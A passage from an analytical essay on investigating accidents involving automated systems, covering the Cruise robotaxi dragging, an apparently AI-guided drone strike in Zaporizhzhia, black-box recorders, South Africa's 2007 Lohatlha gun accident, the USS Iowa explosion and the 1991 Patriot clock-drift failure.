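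Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can tell how much the recovered data affected the percentages. But the data could be recovered only because somebody had kept the computer. If a salvage yard had crushed it, Tesla's wrong answer would probably have gone uncorrected.

### Cruise: the operator shows part of the record

A complete record doesn't help an investigator who sees only part of it. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over instead of staying put, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

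Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the department learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department received the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, also left out the dragging.

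Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024 the firm reported that employees had decided to rely on the video and had tried to play regulators all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. Nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, although many people at Cruise already knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that executives had set out to deceive them. Cruise was paying the firm, which gave it some reason to prefer that explanation. The bad connection also can't explain why the written report left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

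Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under that agreement, which let it avoid a trial if it kept to the terms. It also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. These sums were small for a company its size, and losing the permits hurt it far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The video was genuine, so checking its hash would not have revealed a problem. Regulators needed their own copy of the complete file, with its start and end times, before anyone played it for them. They could also have asked for the car's movement log, which would have shown that the car moved again after its first stop.

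### Zaporizhzhia: no log from the weapon

Investigators of a battlefield strike may have no maker or operator to question. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. That evening, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) relayed official statements that reported two dead and nine injured and did not mention AI.

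Three days earlier, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, had warned that Russia was using an autonomous version of the Molniya in large numbers around the city (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). In August, Kramer's New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* connected the deaths to this version, drawing on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that had examined the wreckage. According to these sources, people programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station, and once it was close the software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

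The drones had no antenna, which is part of the evidence for this. An explosion can tear an antenna off, but Ukraine also recovered unexploded Molniyas without one. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six and that none of them was transmitting. A pilot who steers by radio needs live video from the drone, so a radio pilot is very unlikely. The lack of transmissions is also evidence against the older method, in which a pilot picks the target on a screen and the machine only follows it for the last stretch.

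A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also emit no radio signal. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reported on 9 July that Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya. Such a drone unwinds the cable behind it, so a spool in the wreckage would identify it. The Ukrainian account doesn't mention a spool.

A drone that flew without a pilot may not have selected its own target. Many older weapons fly to preset coordinates without a link to an operator.

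The recovered computer narrows this down only a little. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it was a Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars and can recognise objects in video. It can also keep a drone on course by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, and the Ukrainian experts found such pictures on the recovered module. From the hardware alone, an investigator could not tell whether the module was there to navigate or to pick targets.

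The software is much better evidence. Officials said that the module's data was unencrypted and that the code showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If they read it correctly, the drone was able to select a target. To show that it did so on 6 July, investigators would need a time-stamped record of the camera's images, what the software labelled as a propane tank, and how the drone steered in response. Ukraine has published no such record, and the drone may never have made one.

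The link between the code and the fatal drone also depends on the officials' word. They showed reporters debris from two unexploded drones, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukraine has an obvious interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. It could easily strengthen its case by giving an outside laboratory a hashed copy of the module's storage and a custody record linking the module to the wreck at the petrol station. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, told Kramer that the module was the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The evidence supports that claim well, though it is more modest than a claim about what a particular drone did autonomously.

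Nobody disputes that people chose the petrol station. The software picked out at most a spot within it, so it is unclear whether the machine selected a target at all, as with the drone swarm sent after scattered tanks. The drone then failed to get around a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), so bad navigation may have determined who died. Local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming these test flights at civilian objects such as fuel pumps. An inquiry into fault should therefore start with whoever entered a petrol station as the destination, even if the Ukrainians misread the code.

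### The ethical black box

In all three cases the investigators had to rely on whatever data the designers had happened to store. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist, proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and the relevant parts of the machine's internal state. They argued that without one, investigators would struggle to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and the public would be unlikely to trust these machines.

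Unlike an ordinary crash recorder, this one also stores the system's internal state. A recorder that stored only speed, steering and braking would have shown that the Uber car in Tempe slowed too late, but not the changing labels that explained why. In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues turned the idea into a draft open standard for social robots, whose time-stamped records can include the robot's decisions and the reasons for them.

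Other standards partly cover the same subject. IEEE 7001, a 2021 engineering standard that Winfield helped to lead, defines levels of transparency that designers can aim for and assessors can test. It is meant to serve accident investigators, among others. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in cars, requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. The recorder must hold at least 2,500 such events. These records would settle most arguments about whether the car or the driver was in control. But they would explain very little about a case like Tempe, where everyone agreed that the system was driving and the dispute was over what it had perceived.

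### Secrecy, bandwidth and capture

Armed forces object to such recorders more strongly than carmakers do, because an enemy could learn as much from a detailed log as from a full accident report. Encryption deals with part of this problem. In public-key encryption, one key locks data and a different key unlocks it. A weapon could carry only the locking key, so that an enemy who captured it could not read the entries it had already locked. The force could also split the unlocking key with an outside body, so that neither could open the log alone. But the force could still keep the log shut by refusing to supply its half.

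The capture of a weapon is a real worry, but an encrypted log adds little to what the weapon itself gives away. The software has to be on board for the weapon to work, and the Ukrainians say they learned the routes and target types of the AI Molniya brought down over Zaporizhzhia from its software and stored images. Beskrestnov said the drone also had a separate circuit meant to blow it up when someone opened the top cover, so bomb-disposal teams have to reach such wreckage before investigators do.

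A recorder can store its data on board instead of transmitting it, which weakens the bandwidth objection. It can also save only some of the data. If a system tracks 50 objects and saves 100 bytes about each of them ten times a second, it records 50 kilobytes a second, or 180 megabytes an hour, which fits easily on a cheap memory card. Raw video takes far more space, so the recorder could keep it only for the minutes around each engagement. Engineers would also need to prove that the recorder cannot interfere with the weapon. In the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders left data recorders off their Patriot batteries because they feared such interference.

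Records are hardest to preserve on small one-way drones. An airliner's recorder survives crashes because of heavy armour, which a cheap plywood drone could not carry, and anything lighter may not survive the warhead. The practical answer is to keep the record at the launch site: the destination, the kinds of target the software may attack, a hash of the software, the launch time and the name of the person who loaded the mission. For a drone like the Molniya, that file would be better evidence of who chose the target than any wreckage. However, the side that launched the attack would hold the file. Its commanders could use it at once, but an outside investigator would probably have to wait for a court order, a change of government or the end of the war.

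## Testing whether the hardware failed

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during a training exercise at Lohatlha, in South Africa's Northern Cape. No log from the gun has become public, so the available evidence is a broken part, witnesses' accounts and the findings officials chose to announce. Officials said a mechanical failure had caused the deaths and nobody had been negligent. The evidence for a mechanical failure is fairly good, but the evidence against negligence is much weaker.

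### The stoppage, the repair and the swing

The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament an account four days later (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns, made by the Swiss firm Oerlikon, stood in a line 20 metres apart. Their crews were using live ammunition for the first time, against ground targets 1.5 to 2 kilometres away. Two days earlier another battery had done the same exercise, and all eight guns had fired 500 to 800 rounds each without trouble.

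In electric mode, the guns' barrels moved within safety limits that the crew had set in a computer. In manual mode, the crew aimed the gun at the target and clamped the barrel in place. Lekota said the crews had set the guns to manual that day.

Soon after firing began, the gun at the right-hand end of the line had a stoppage. Technicians repaired it while the other seven continued to fire, which Lekota called a normal drill. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired a burst along the line. The burst hit the next gun and killed or injured soldiers at all the guns beyond it. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

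### The "robot cannon"

Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) had already reported a different story in *9 killed in army horror*, published the day after the accident. They wrote that a "computer gremlin" had taken over the gun, which swung through 360 degrees and sprayed hundreds of shells while an officer tried in vain to shut it down. A defence force spokesman told them he assumed the problem was mechanical, but he also said that the gun was computerised and had opened fire uncontrollably.

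A more specific source for the software theory was Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on two upgrade programmes for South Africa's air-defence artillery in the mid-1990s. Young told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. During firing trials he had seen a gun go out of control several times. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop it swinging, but the gun eventually knocked the poles down. He had also heard that Oerlikon had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa automated its guns anyway, and did so without Oerlikon's help because the country was under an arms embargo.

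Young was describing how engineers had modified the guns a decade earlier, and did not say which mode the crew was using at Lohatlha. But Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) used his remarks to report that the gun was under fully automatic control when it killed the soldiers. Boing Boing (2007) quoted a Wired blog post that called advanced weapons of this kind "essentially robotic". Democracy Now! still called the gun robotic in its 23 October headline, *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007), a week after the minister had told parliament that the guns were in manual mode.

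The gun could work as an automated weapon, but if Lekota was right about the setting, the crew was using it that morning much like an ordinary cannon.

Some experts doubted from the start that software was to blame. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says*, Jim O'Halloran of the reference work Jane's Land-Based Air Defence suggested that a jammed shell had gone off in the breech and ignited the ammunition in the canisters, which sent the turret spinning. He was also guessing, and the official inquiry later concluded that a different mechanical failure was the cause.

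### How many shells did it fire?

Published accounts of the burst differ so much that some must be wrong, and the gun's rate of fire helps show which. Hosken and colleagues gave the rate as 550 rounds a minute, or about nine a second, which matches the published specification for each barrel.

The minister's written text describes a burst of 15 to 20 shots from one barrel "in under a second". The Mail & Guardian's report of the same speech, *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), gives the same number of shots in an eighth of a second. Three months later, Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reported that the gun had fired eight shells in two seconds.

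| Account | Rate it implies, in rounds a minute | Could one barrel do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight shells in two seconds (Engelbrecht) | 240 | Yes, but a continuous burst of eight would take only about 0.8 seconds |
| 15 to 20 shells in under a second (Lekota) | More than 900 to 1,200 | No; two barrels together just could |
| 15 to 20 shells in an eighth of a second (Mail & Guardian) | 7,200 to 9,600 | No; one barrel would fire one or two shells |
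| Two 250-round magazines emptied (Hosken and colleagues) | 550 for each barrel | Yes, if both barrels fired for about 27 seconds |

A burst of that size could not have lasted only an eighth of a second. The figure may be a shell's flight time that somebody mistook for the length of the burst, but that is only a guess. Shells leave this gun at about 1,175 metres a second, so one would cross the 140 metres from the first gun to the last in roughly an eighth of a second.

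The minister's figure doesn't fit a single barrel either, though it comes closer, because one barrel needs between 1.5 and 2 seconds to fire 15 to 20 shells. Either both barrels fired, the burst lasted longer than he said, or it contained fewer shells. His account and Engelbrecht's would both be possible if their durations were swapped, because eight shells take just under a second and 15 to 20 take about two. Reporters or officials may have combined the count from one witness with the timing from another.

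The account that the gun emptied its magazines has other problems. According to Lekota, each magazine held up to 137 rounds, not 250, so a barrel would need 15 seconds of continuous fire to empty a full one. According to the press report of his speech, the casualties were hit from the right, and those who lost hands or legs lost the right one. These injuries fit a short burst fired along the line from its right-hand end much better than a gun spinning in full circles for half a minute. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) combined two of the accounts and reported that the gun ran out of ammunition after an eighth of a second, by which time it could have fired only a shell or two.

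The length of the burst is evidence of which parts failed. If the gun kept firing until its magazines were empty and nobody could stop it, something was wrong with the firing mechanism as well as the part that turned the gun. If it fired for only a second or two, the trigger may have worked normally, since the crew had just resumed firing and only the direction of the barrel needed to go wrong.

### What broke

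The police investigated with forensic experts, the Labour Department carried out its own inquiry, and the chief of the army appointed a retired major general, Johan Jooste, to head a military board of inquiry. Lekota told reporters that Jooste was not "beholden" to anybody. The board had to establish the cause, any criminal or civil liability, and ways to prevent a repeat, according to Mail & Guardian's *Investigation into military accident under way* (2007). It was therefore both a safety investigation and an inquiry into fault. Meanwhile, the defence force stopped firing any of its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, according to a parliamentary reply recorded by People's Assembly.

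The minister announced the board's findings on 25 January 2008. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that the connection between the "hand-motor actuator selector" lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun left and right, had broken on the gun, which the army knew as gun 124. The lever's name suggests that it switches the gearbox between a hand crank and a motor. If so, a broken connection could leave the gearbox engaged with the motor while the lever pointed to "hand". The announcement did not explain the mechanism in this much detail, but this reading would explain why the gun swung under power although its crew had set it to manual.

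It leaves two gaps. A motor connected to a gearbox still needs something to make it turn, and nobody has said publicly what did. It could have been a stray signal from the gun's electronics, so a broken link does not by itself rule out that the wiring or software contributed. Engelbrecht reported that both the board and the police had ruled out a software glitch, but did not say how. The other gap concerns the clamp. Lekota had said that in manual mode the crew clamps the barrel so that it cannot move. The clamp must have failed, or someone must have released it, perhaps during the repair, and not put it back.

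### Ten guns in 48

The board also reported that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins and that the same kind of pin had failed on a gun in another country. The maker had not told South Africa about that failure. Lekota added that the maker had not explained how to correct pin failures or what maintenance the part needed.

Ten in 48 is about one in five. A part that breaks that often has a problem throughout the fleet, whether in its design, its material, its maintenance or the way crews use it. The army received these guns in 1991, so the pins had up to 16 years to wear. Lekota had little reason to exaggerate the number, because it was embarrassing for the army to have kept guns with broken pins in its fleet without knowing it.

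But the figure is weaker evidence about gun 124 than it looks, because broken pins were so common. Suppose the investigators thought, before opening the gearbox, that the pin and some other cause were equally likely. If the pin was the cause, they were bound to find it broken. If the cause was something else, they still had about a one-in-five chance of finding it broken. Finding a broken pin would therefore raise the probability that it was to blame from 50% to about 83%, which leaves room for doubt. If gun 124 had been the only one of the 48 with a sheared pin, the discovery would have been far stronger evidence.

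The violent swing might also have broken the pin, in which case the accident caused the damage. An engineer can often tell which happened by examining the broken surfaces under a microscope. Metal that cracks slowly over thousands of small loads usually shows fine lines where the crack advanced, while a single overload leaves a rougher break. Slow cracking would mean the pin was failing before that morning.

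The count also doesn't show why the pins sheared, so we can't use it to divide the blame between the maker, who may have designed a weak part, and the army, which may have neglected it. There is no public report that any of the other guns with sheared pins swung out of control, so a sheared pin was probably not enough by itself to cause this.

### Was nobody negligent?

Engelbrecht reported that the board and the police both attributed the accident to "mechanical error" and "not human negligence". But even if the pin caused the swing, somebody may still have been at fault for not replacing it, or for not making sure that a swinging gun could not hit anyone. Similarly, a probable IFF failure on a British Tornado in 2003 did not settle whether the missile crew that shot it down was right to fire.

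Young made the most specific objection, telling Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence because his information suggested that the gun's end-stops were not in place. End-stops are physical barriers that prevent a gun from turning beyond a chosen arc. Young said they would also have cut off the mounting's electrical and hydraulic systems, and that fitting them should be standard procedure. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, similarly referred in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* to "static safety pins" that limit the area into which the gun can fire.

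If the end-stops were missing, the broken pin would still explain why the gun moved, but not why it could turn far enough to point at seven other crews. Whoever prepared the gun or wrote the range's safety rules would be responsible for that. Young did not say where his information came from, and his company had worked on the upgrades, so he was not a disinterested witness. But his claim is easy to check, because the police would have seen whether gun 124 had end-stops when they examined it. Neither Semono's nor Engelbrecht's report of the official findings includes this detail.

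Gun 124 swung just after technicians had worked on it. Two days earlier, the eight guns had fired thousands of rounds without incident. The timing alone proves little, since a worn pin could break at any time and a stoppage usually involves the ammunition feed or the breech, not the traverse. But the technicians may have released the clamp, moved the selector lever or switched on the power to reach the jam. No public list shows everything they touched, in order. An investigator would want that list and a statement of who checked the gun before the crew fired again.

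If Young's account of the trials is right, people working on the army's upgrade programme saw one of these guns swing out of control more than ten years before Lohatlha. The cause may have been different, because those trials involved automated guns, not guns on manual. But having to restrain a gun with a rope and two steel poles would still have been a warning to fit proper stops.

The board's recommendations are hard to reconcile with a simple accident. It wanted engineers to redesign the guns for safer handling and the army to test them again before returning them to service. Crews were not to use the guns, even for training, until technicians had inspected and maintained them, and training was to take place without live ammunition. If the problem had been one unlucky breakage, the army could have replaced the pins. A redesign implies that the board considered the gun unsafe as it stood,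 and requalification implies that it no longer trusted the tests the gun had already passed. Neither recommendation proves negligence, because an accident can reveal problems that nobody could reasonably have known about before. But somebody had approved the design, the modifications and the maintenance schedule, and the announced findings did not cover whether those decisions were reasonable at the time.

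The board's technical work may have been too narrow to settle this. A conference abstract by Kirsten (2008), in *Accident investigation*, states that a failure review board identified the failure and that the technical committee then had to investigate it. Lekota described the committee's leaders as independent engineers and scientists, and they may have investigated the pin very well. But specialists asked to explain a broken part will not necessarily ask why nobody had fitted a second barrier.

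The soldiers' union drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. In Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007), it argued that the police finding of a mechanical malfunction confirmed its concerns about the age and maintenance of the guns, and implied that the defence department was legally liable. The malfunction alone did not prove this, because a part can break in a well-maintained gun. But a month later the minister announced that ten pins had sheared, which considerably strengthened the union's complaint about maintenance.

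### Blaming the maker

The finding suited nearly everyone in South Africa who might otherwise have been at fault. If the maker had hidden a known defect, no one could have expected the technicians to look for it, and the officers who ran the exercise had no reason to plan for a swinging gun. The finding also drew attention away from Armscor, the state agency that bought and upgraded weapons. Young said Armscor funded projects one year at a time, which often left them rushed. The defence department faced demands for compensation from injured soldiers and the families of the dead, and the finding allowed it to blame the maker.

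Only the maker had a clear interest in disputing the finding, and its account is missing. Lekota would not name the company, although newspapers had called the gun an Oerlikon since the day after the accident. He said he did not know whether the company had accepted responsibility, and that the government had not decided whether to take action against it. Oerlikon's local agent did not respond when ITWeb asked for comment in October, and no later reply from the company has surfaced.

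If South Africa modified the guns during the embargo, without the maker's involvement and against its advice, the maker could argue that it was no longer responsible for how they behaved. The date of the failure abroad would also matter. If it happened during the embargo, the company might not have reported it because it had no normal dealings with the South African army, but silence about a later failure would be much harder to excuse. Lekota gave no date, did not name the country, and did not know whether anyone had died there.

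The full report might answer these questions, but the government does not appear to have released it. Lekota had promised a transparent investigation. In January 2008, however, his spokesman said the full report was unlikely to be released, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). Groenewald objected that people needed the report to see how the inquiry had reached its conclusion. A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete but said the chief of the defence force would tell her the findings in person, if she asked, because the matter was sensitive.

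An inquest was the other way to get a public answer. The police had handed their file to the provincial director of public prosecutions, and Engelbrecht expected the director to order a formal inquest with public hearings. No record of an outcome has surfaced, and it is unclear whether the inquest took place.

### The USS Iowa: the navy blames a sailor

An American inquiry two decades earlier made the opposite mistake. On 19 April 1989 an explosion in a gun turret killed 47 sailors aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The gun was not automated. Its crew was using a powered rammer to push bags of propellant in behind the shell when the propellant ignited, with the breech still open. That September the US Navy concluded that one of the dead, Clayton Hartwig, had most probably caused the explosion deliberately with a detonator. It relied on chemical traces from the gun and a psychological profile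 that the FBI compiled after his death.

Congress's auditors reviewed the finding and asked Sandia National Laboratories to examine the technical evidence. Sandia's scientists found that the chemical traces could have come from ordinary sources, such as seawater and the fluids sailors used on the gun. They also found that the rammer had pushed the bags more than half a metre too far. Each bag contained a loose layer of powder pellets at one end, and the scientists suspected that a fast, hard push could crush those pellets and ignite the powder.

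Small-scale tests supported the idea. In May 1990 the navy ran full-scale tests in which a falling weight imitated the force of the rammer, and the powder exploded on the eighteenth drop. The navy suspended firing of its 16-inch guns and reopened the investigation. In October 1991 it said that it could not establish the cause, and expressed regret to Hartwig's family.

The tests showed that ramming could ignite the powder, but not that it had done so on 19 April. They still undermined the case against Hartwig, since the navy had considered sabotage the most probable explanation partly because it believed it had ruled out an accident.

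South African engineers could have run a similar test. At least nine other guns in the army's fleet had sheared pins. On an empty range, the engineers could have set one of these guns to manual, released the clamp, switched on the power and watched whether it swung. They could then have repeated the test with the end-stops fitted. If anyone did this, the results have not been made public.

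## Testing whether the software failed

A software fault leaves no broken part to examine, but investigators can often reproduce it, because a program that engineers wrote line by line does the same thing whenever it starts from the same state with the same inputs. Faults in learned models are harder to trace. In the best-known military case, anyone can check the central error with a calculator.

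The people in that case died because the weapon did not fire. On the evening of 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a building used as a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A battery of Patriots, American surface-to-air missiles made by Raytheon, was guarding the nearby air base but never engaged the Scud. Iraq had launched the missile, and investigators had to explain why the defence failed.

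### From a tenth of a second to 687 metres

*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's weapons control computer. When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next. It then processed only the echoes from that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer confirmed that it was a Scud and the battery could fire, but an error in the computer's time put the gate in the wrong place.

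GAO published the size of the time error. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a July 1992 article, worked out where it came from. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started, as a whole number. After 100 hours the count was 3,600,000.
2. To convert the count to seconds, the program multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has no end, just as a third has no end in decimals. It begins 0.000110011001100 and keeps repeating.
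3. The computer's registers, the small stores it calculates with, held 24 bits. The program kept 23 binary digits after the point and cut off the rest, which left about 0.0999999046.
4. Each tick therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. That is an error of about one part in a million, or exactly 2⁻²⁰.
5. Over 3,600,000 ticks, the shortfall grew to 0.3433 seconds.
6. A Scud flying at 2,000 metres a second covers about 687 metres in that time.

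GAO's table also shows the gate moving 687 metres, but its text gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,676 metres a second. At that speed the gate would move only 576 metres.

| Hours running | Time error in seconds | Shift in GAO's table, in metres | Shift at 3,750 mph, in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
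| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 576 |

GAO does not state the speed it used for its table, but dividing the distances by the times gives about 2,000 metres a second. This is probably more accurate than the 3,750 miles an hour (5,500 feet a second) in GAO's text. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, put the speed of the Al-Hussein, Iraq's long-range version of the Scud, at 6,500 to 7,200 feet a second, or roughly 1,980 to 2,195 metres. The speed in GAO's text falls within the range Davis gave for the slower Soviet missile that engineers had prepared the Patriot to counter.

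The conclusion is the same whichever speed is right. Recordings from Israeli batteries showed that the gate had moved by 20% after eight hours, and Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Since the error grows steadily, the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours. After 100 hours, it was five times that limit.

### Two errors that should have cancelled

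Skeel pointed out that multiplying the clock error by the missile's speed doesn't explain the failure, even though it gives the right distance. To predict where a Scud will be, a computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since someone switched the system on. If the program had cut off 0.1 in the same way for both pulses, both times would have been about a third of a second short, and subtracting one from the other would have removed nearly all the error. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would have been about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves two millimetres.

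According to Skeel, the errors stopped cancelling because a repair was incomplete. The original code was about 20 years old, and programmers had modified it several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One change added a subroutine, a reusable piece of code, that converted clock time more accurately. The programmers inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it.

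Suppose the first pulse came exactly 100 hours after start-up and the second came one second later. The old conversion gave the first time as 359,999.6567 seconds. The new one gave the second as 360,001.0000. The computer subtracted the first from the second and got 1.3433 seconds, so it looked for the Scud 687 metres too far along its path.

Skeel did not say who had told him this, and GAO's account mentions no incomplete repair. But GAO's numbers support him, because a shift of hundreds of metres can occur only if two times do not match. If he is right, the old approximation was harmless as long as the program used it everywhere, and the wartime changes introduced the fault, so an investigator who examined only the original design would have blamed the wrong programmers.

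### Fourteen days' notice

Engineers had designed the Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected a battery to stay in one place for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place, ran for days and faced missiles flying more than twice as fast as those aircraft.

The Patriot Project Office, the Army organisation in Huntsville, Alabama, that maintained the software, received the Israeli data on 11 February. It confirmed that the system was losing accuracy and released a corrected program on 16 February. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

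Crews could have protected themselves without the new program by restarting the system every few hours. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, which would have kept the gate close to its target. But on 21 February the office told Patriot users only that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that a software change was on its way, without saying how many hours was too long. Officials told GAO that they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. They had not done the one-line calculation from the Israeli data that would have shown how long that was.

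Earlier press reports differed from GAO's account of the warning. Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that the technicians had sent operators no alert because they considered the problem minor. The Seattle Times' *Patriot missile's tragic failure might have been averted* (1991) drew on internal Army memos. One, dated 20 February, listed the correction among other software improvements, and later memos mentioned neither the tracking problem nor the need to restart. GAO's account, published six months later, is probably more reliable on whether the office sent a warning, since its auditors interviewed the officials and examined the Army's analyses. None of the three accounts describes an instruction to restart.

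The dates make the missing number look worse. A US briefer gave the time of the attack as 8:23 in the evening, when the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The battery must have started by about 4:20 in the afternoon on 21 February, the day the office sent its message. By GAO's estimate, it could no longer track a Scud from around noon the next day. The official briefings collected for Congress in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) mention only one Scud heading for eastern Saudi Arabia between then and the fatal attack. That Scud apparently broke up and fell in the desert, so the crew had little chance to notice the problem.

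### The recorders that stayed off

The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders left the portable ones off because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown. The fear was reasonable, since a battery fired at a Scud less than a minute before impact and even a 60-second restart at the wrong moment could have let a missile through. But the Israelis used recorders on the batteries they controlled, and their data revealed the drift.

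American crews could print a snapshot of a track by pressing a button, but did not do so routinely. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) adds that even the Israelis attached their recorders only late in the war and collected little data. Those data still exposed a fault that nobody had noticed in the American batteries.

The lack of a recording also makes the explanation for 25 February an inference. GAO's auditors read the relevant programs and machine instructions, repeated the key calculations behind the correction and took part in a simulation at the Army's test facility, but they had no record from the battery of where its radar searched that night. In the internet post *Patriot info*, Orr (1991) summarised Aviation Week magazine's rival explanation that this Scud had flown faster than normal and exceeded limits in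 the software, so the system did not treat it as a target.

Clock drift is the much better explanation, because the Israeli measurements, the code and the arithmetic all support it, and the drift alone would have been enough to lose the target. An unusually fast Scud could have contributed, but only a recording of the track could have shown that. Investigators could have tested the drift directly by running the old program on the same simulated Scud twice, once just after start-up and once with the clock at 100 hours, but GAO does not describe such a test.

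The Army later fitted recorders, but this did not permanently solve the problem. According to The Register's *Patriot missile*, physicist Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that the built-in recorder was not running when a Patriot shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

### Software, doctrine or communication

The subtitle of GAO's report attributes the failure at Dhahran to a software problem. That is accurate, but the battery could also have tracked the Scud if its crew had restarted the computer that morning, or if the corrected software had arrived two days sooner.

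In the invented helicopter case, asking what would have prevented the deaths could not rank the causes. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, finds the same problem within the Patriot's design. The program handled time too imprecisely, and it relied on time since start-up when it needed only the time between pulses. Correcting either flaw would have prevented the failure, so Ladkin concludes that any ranking has to come from the standards of software engineering. He wrongly assumes that the battery fired and missed, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

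The label affects who is held responsible and what they have to change. If the software failed, the people who wrote and tested the wartime changes are responsible, and the remedy is to correct the program and run a long test, as the Army did. GAO names the Project Office as the source of the changes, while Davis describes the Army and Raytheon working on them together, so it is unclear whose programmers missed the remaining places in the code.

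Investigators who call it a failure of doctrine will look at the officers who kept a mobile system running in one place for days without limiting its run time. Those officers would have needed a rule on restarts and someone to enforce it. If investigators call it a failure of communication, they will look at the Project Office, which knew about the drift and left crews to guess what "very long" meant.

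The case against the Project Office over its warning is the most convincing. The office had the data for two weeks, and the temporary remedy took 90 seconds and required no new equipment. In its defence, it corrected the program within five days of receiving the data, during a war, and had no report of a battery losing a Scud this way. It also assumed that crews restarted their computers often, and Stars and Stripes reported that they usually did. But the office could have checked. Davis mentions that another Army office was telephoning units in the Gulf to compile a record of Patriot engagements, and someone could have asked those units how long they left their computers on.

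The only known warning to the crew contained no number, so there is little basis for blaming them. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* found no fault with the troops who operated the Patriots during the war.

The Army's public account was less complete than its internal one. The Seattle Times reported that when the Army announced the results of its investigation in June 1991, it did not mention that a brief shutdown might have prevented the failure. The software error was somewhat embarrassing to admit, but the Army had already corrected it, whereas admitting that a restart would have been enough would have raised the question of why nobody told the crew. An appendix to the Army's history of the war, *The Patriot Air Defense System*, also omits the software error and records only that a lone Scud "got by" the defences.

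### Would a Patriot have stopped the Scud?

Even a working Patriot battery might have missed, so the importance of the fault depends on how often Patriots destroyed the Scuds they engaged. Official estimates of that rate fell sharply after the war.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Result against the Scuds engaged |
|---|---|---|
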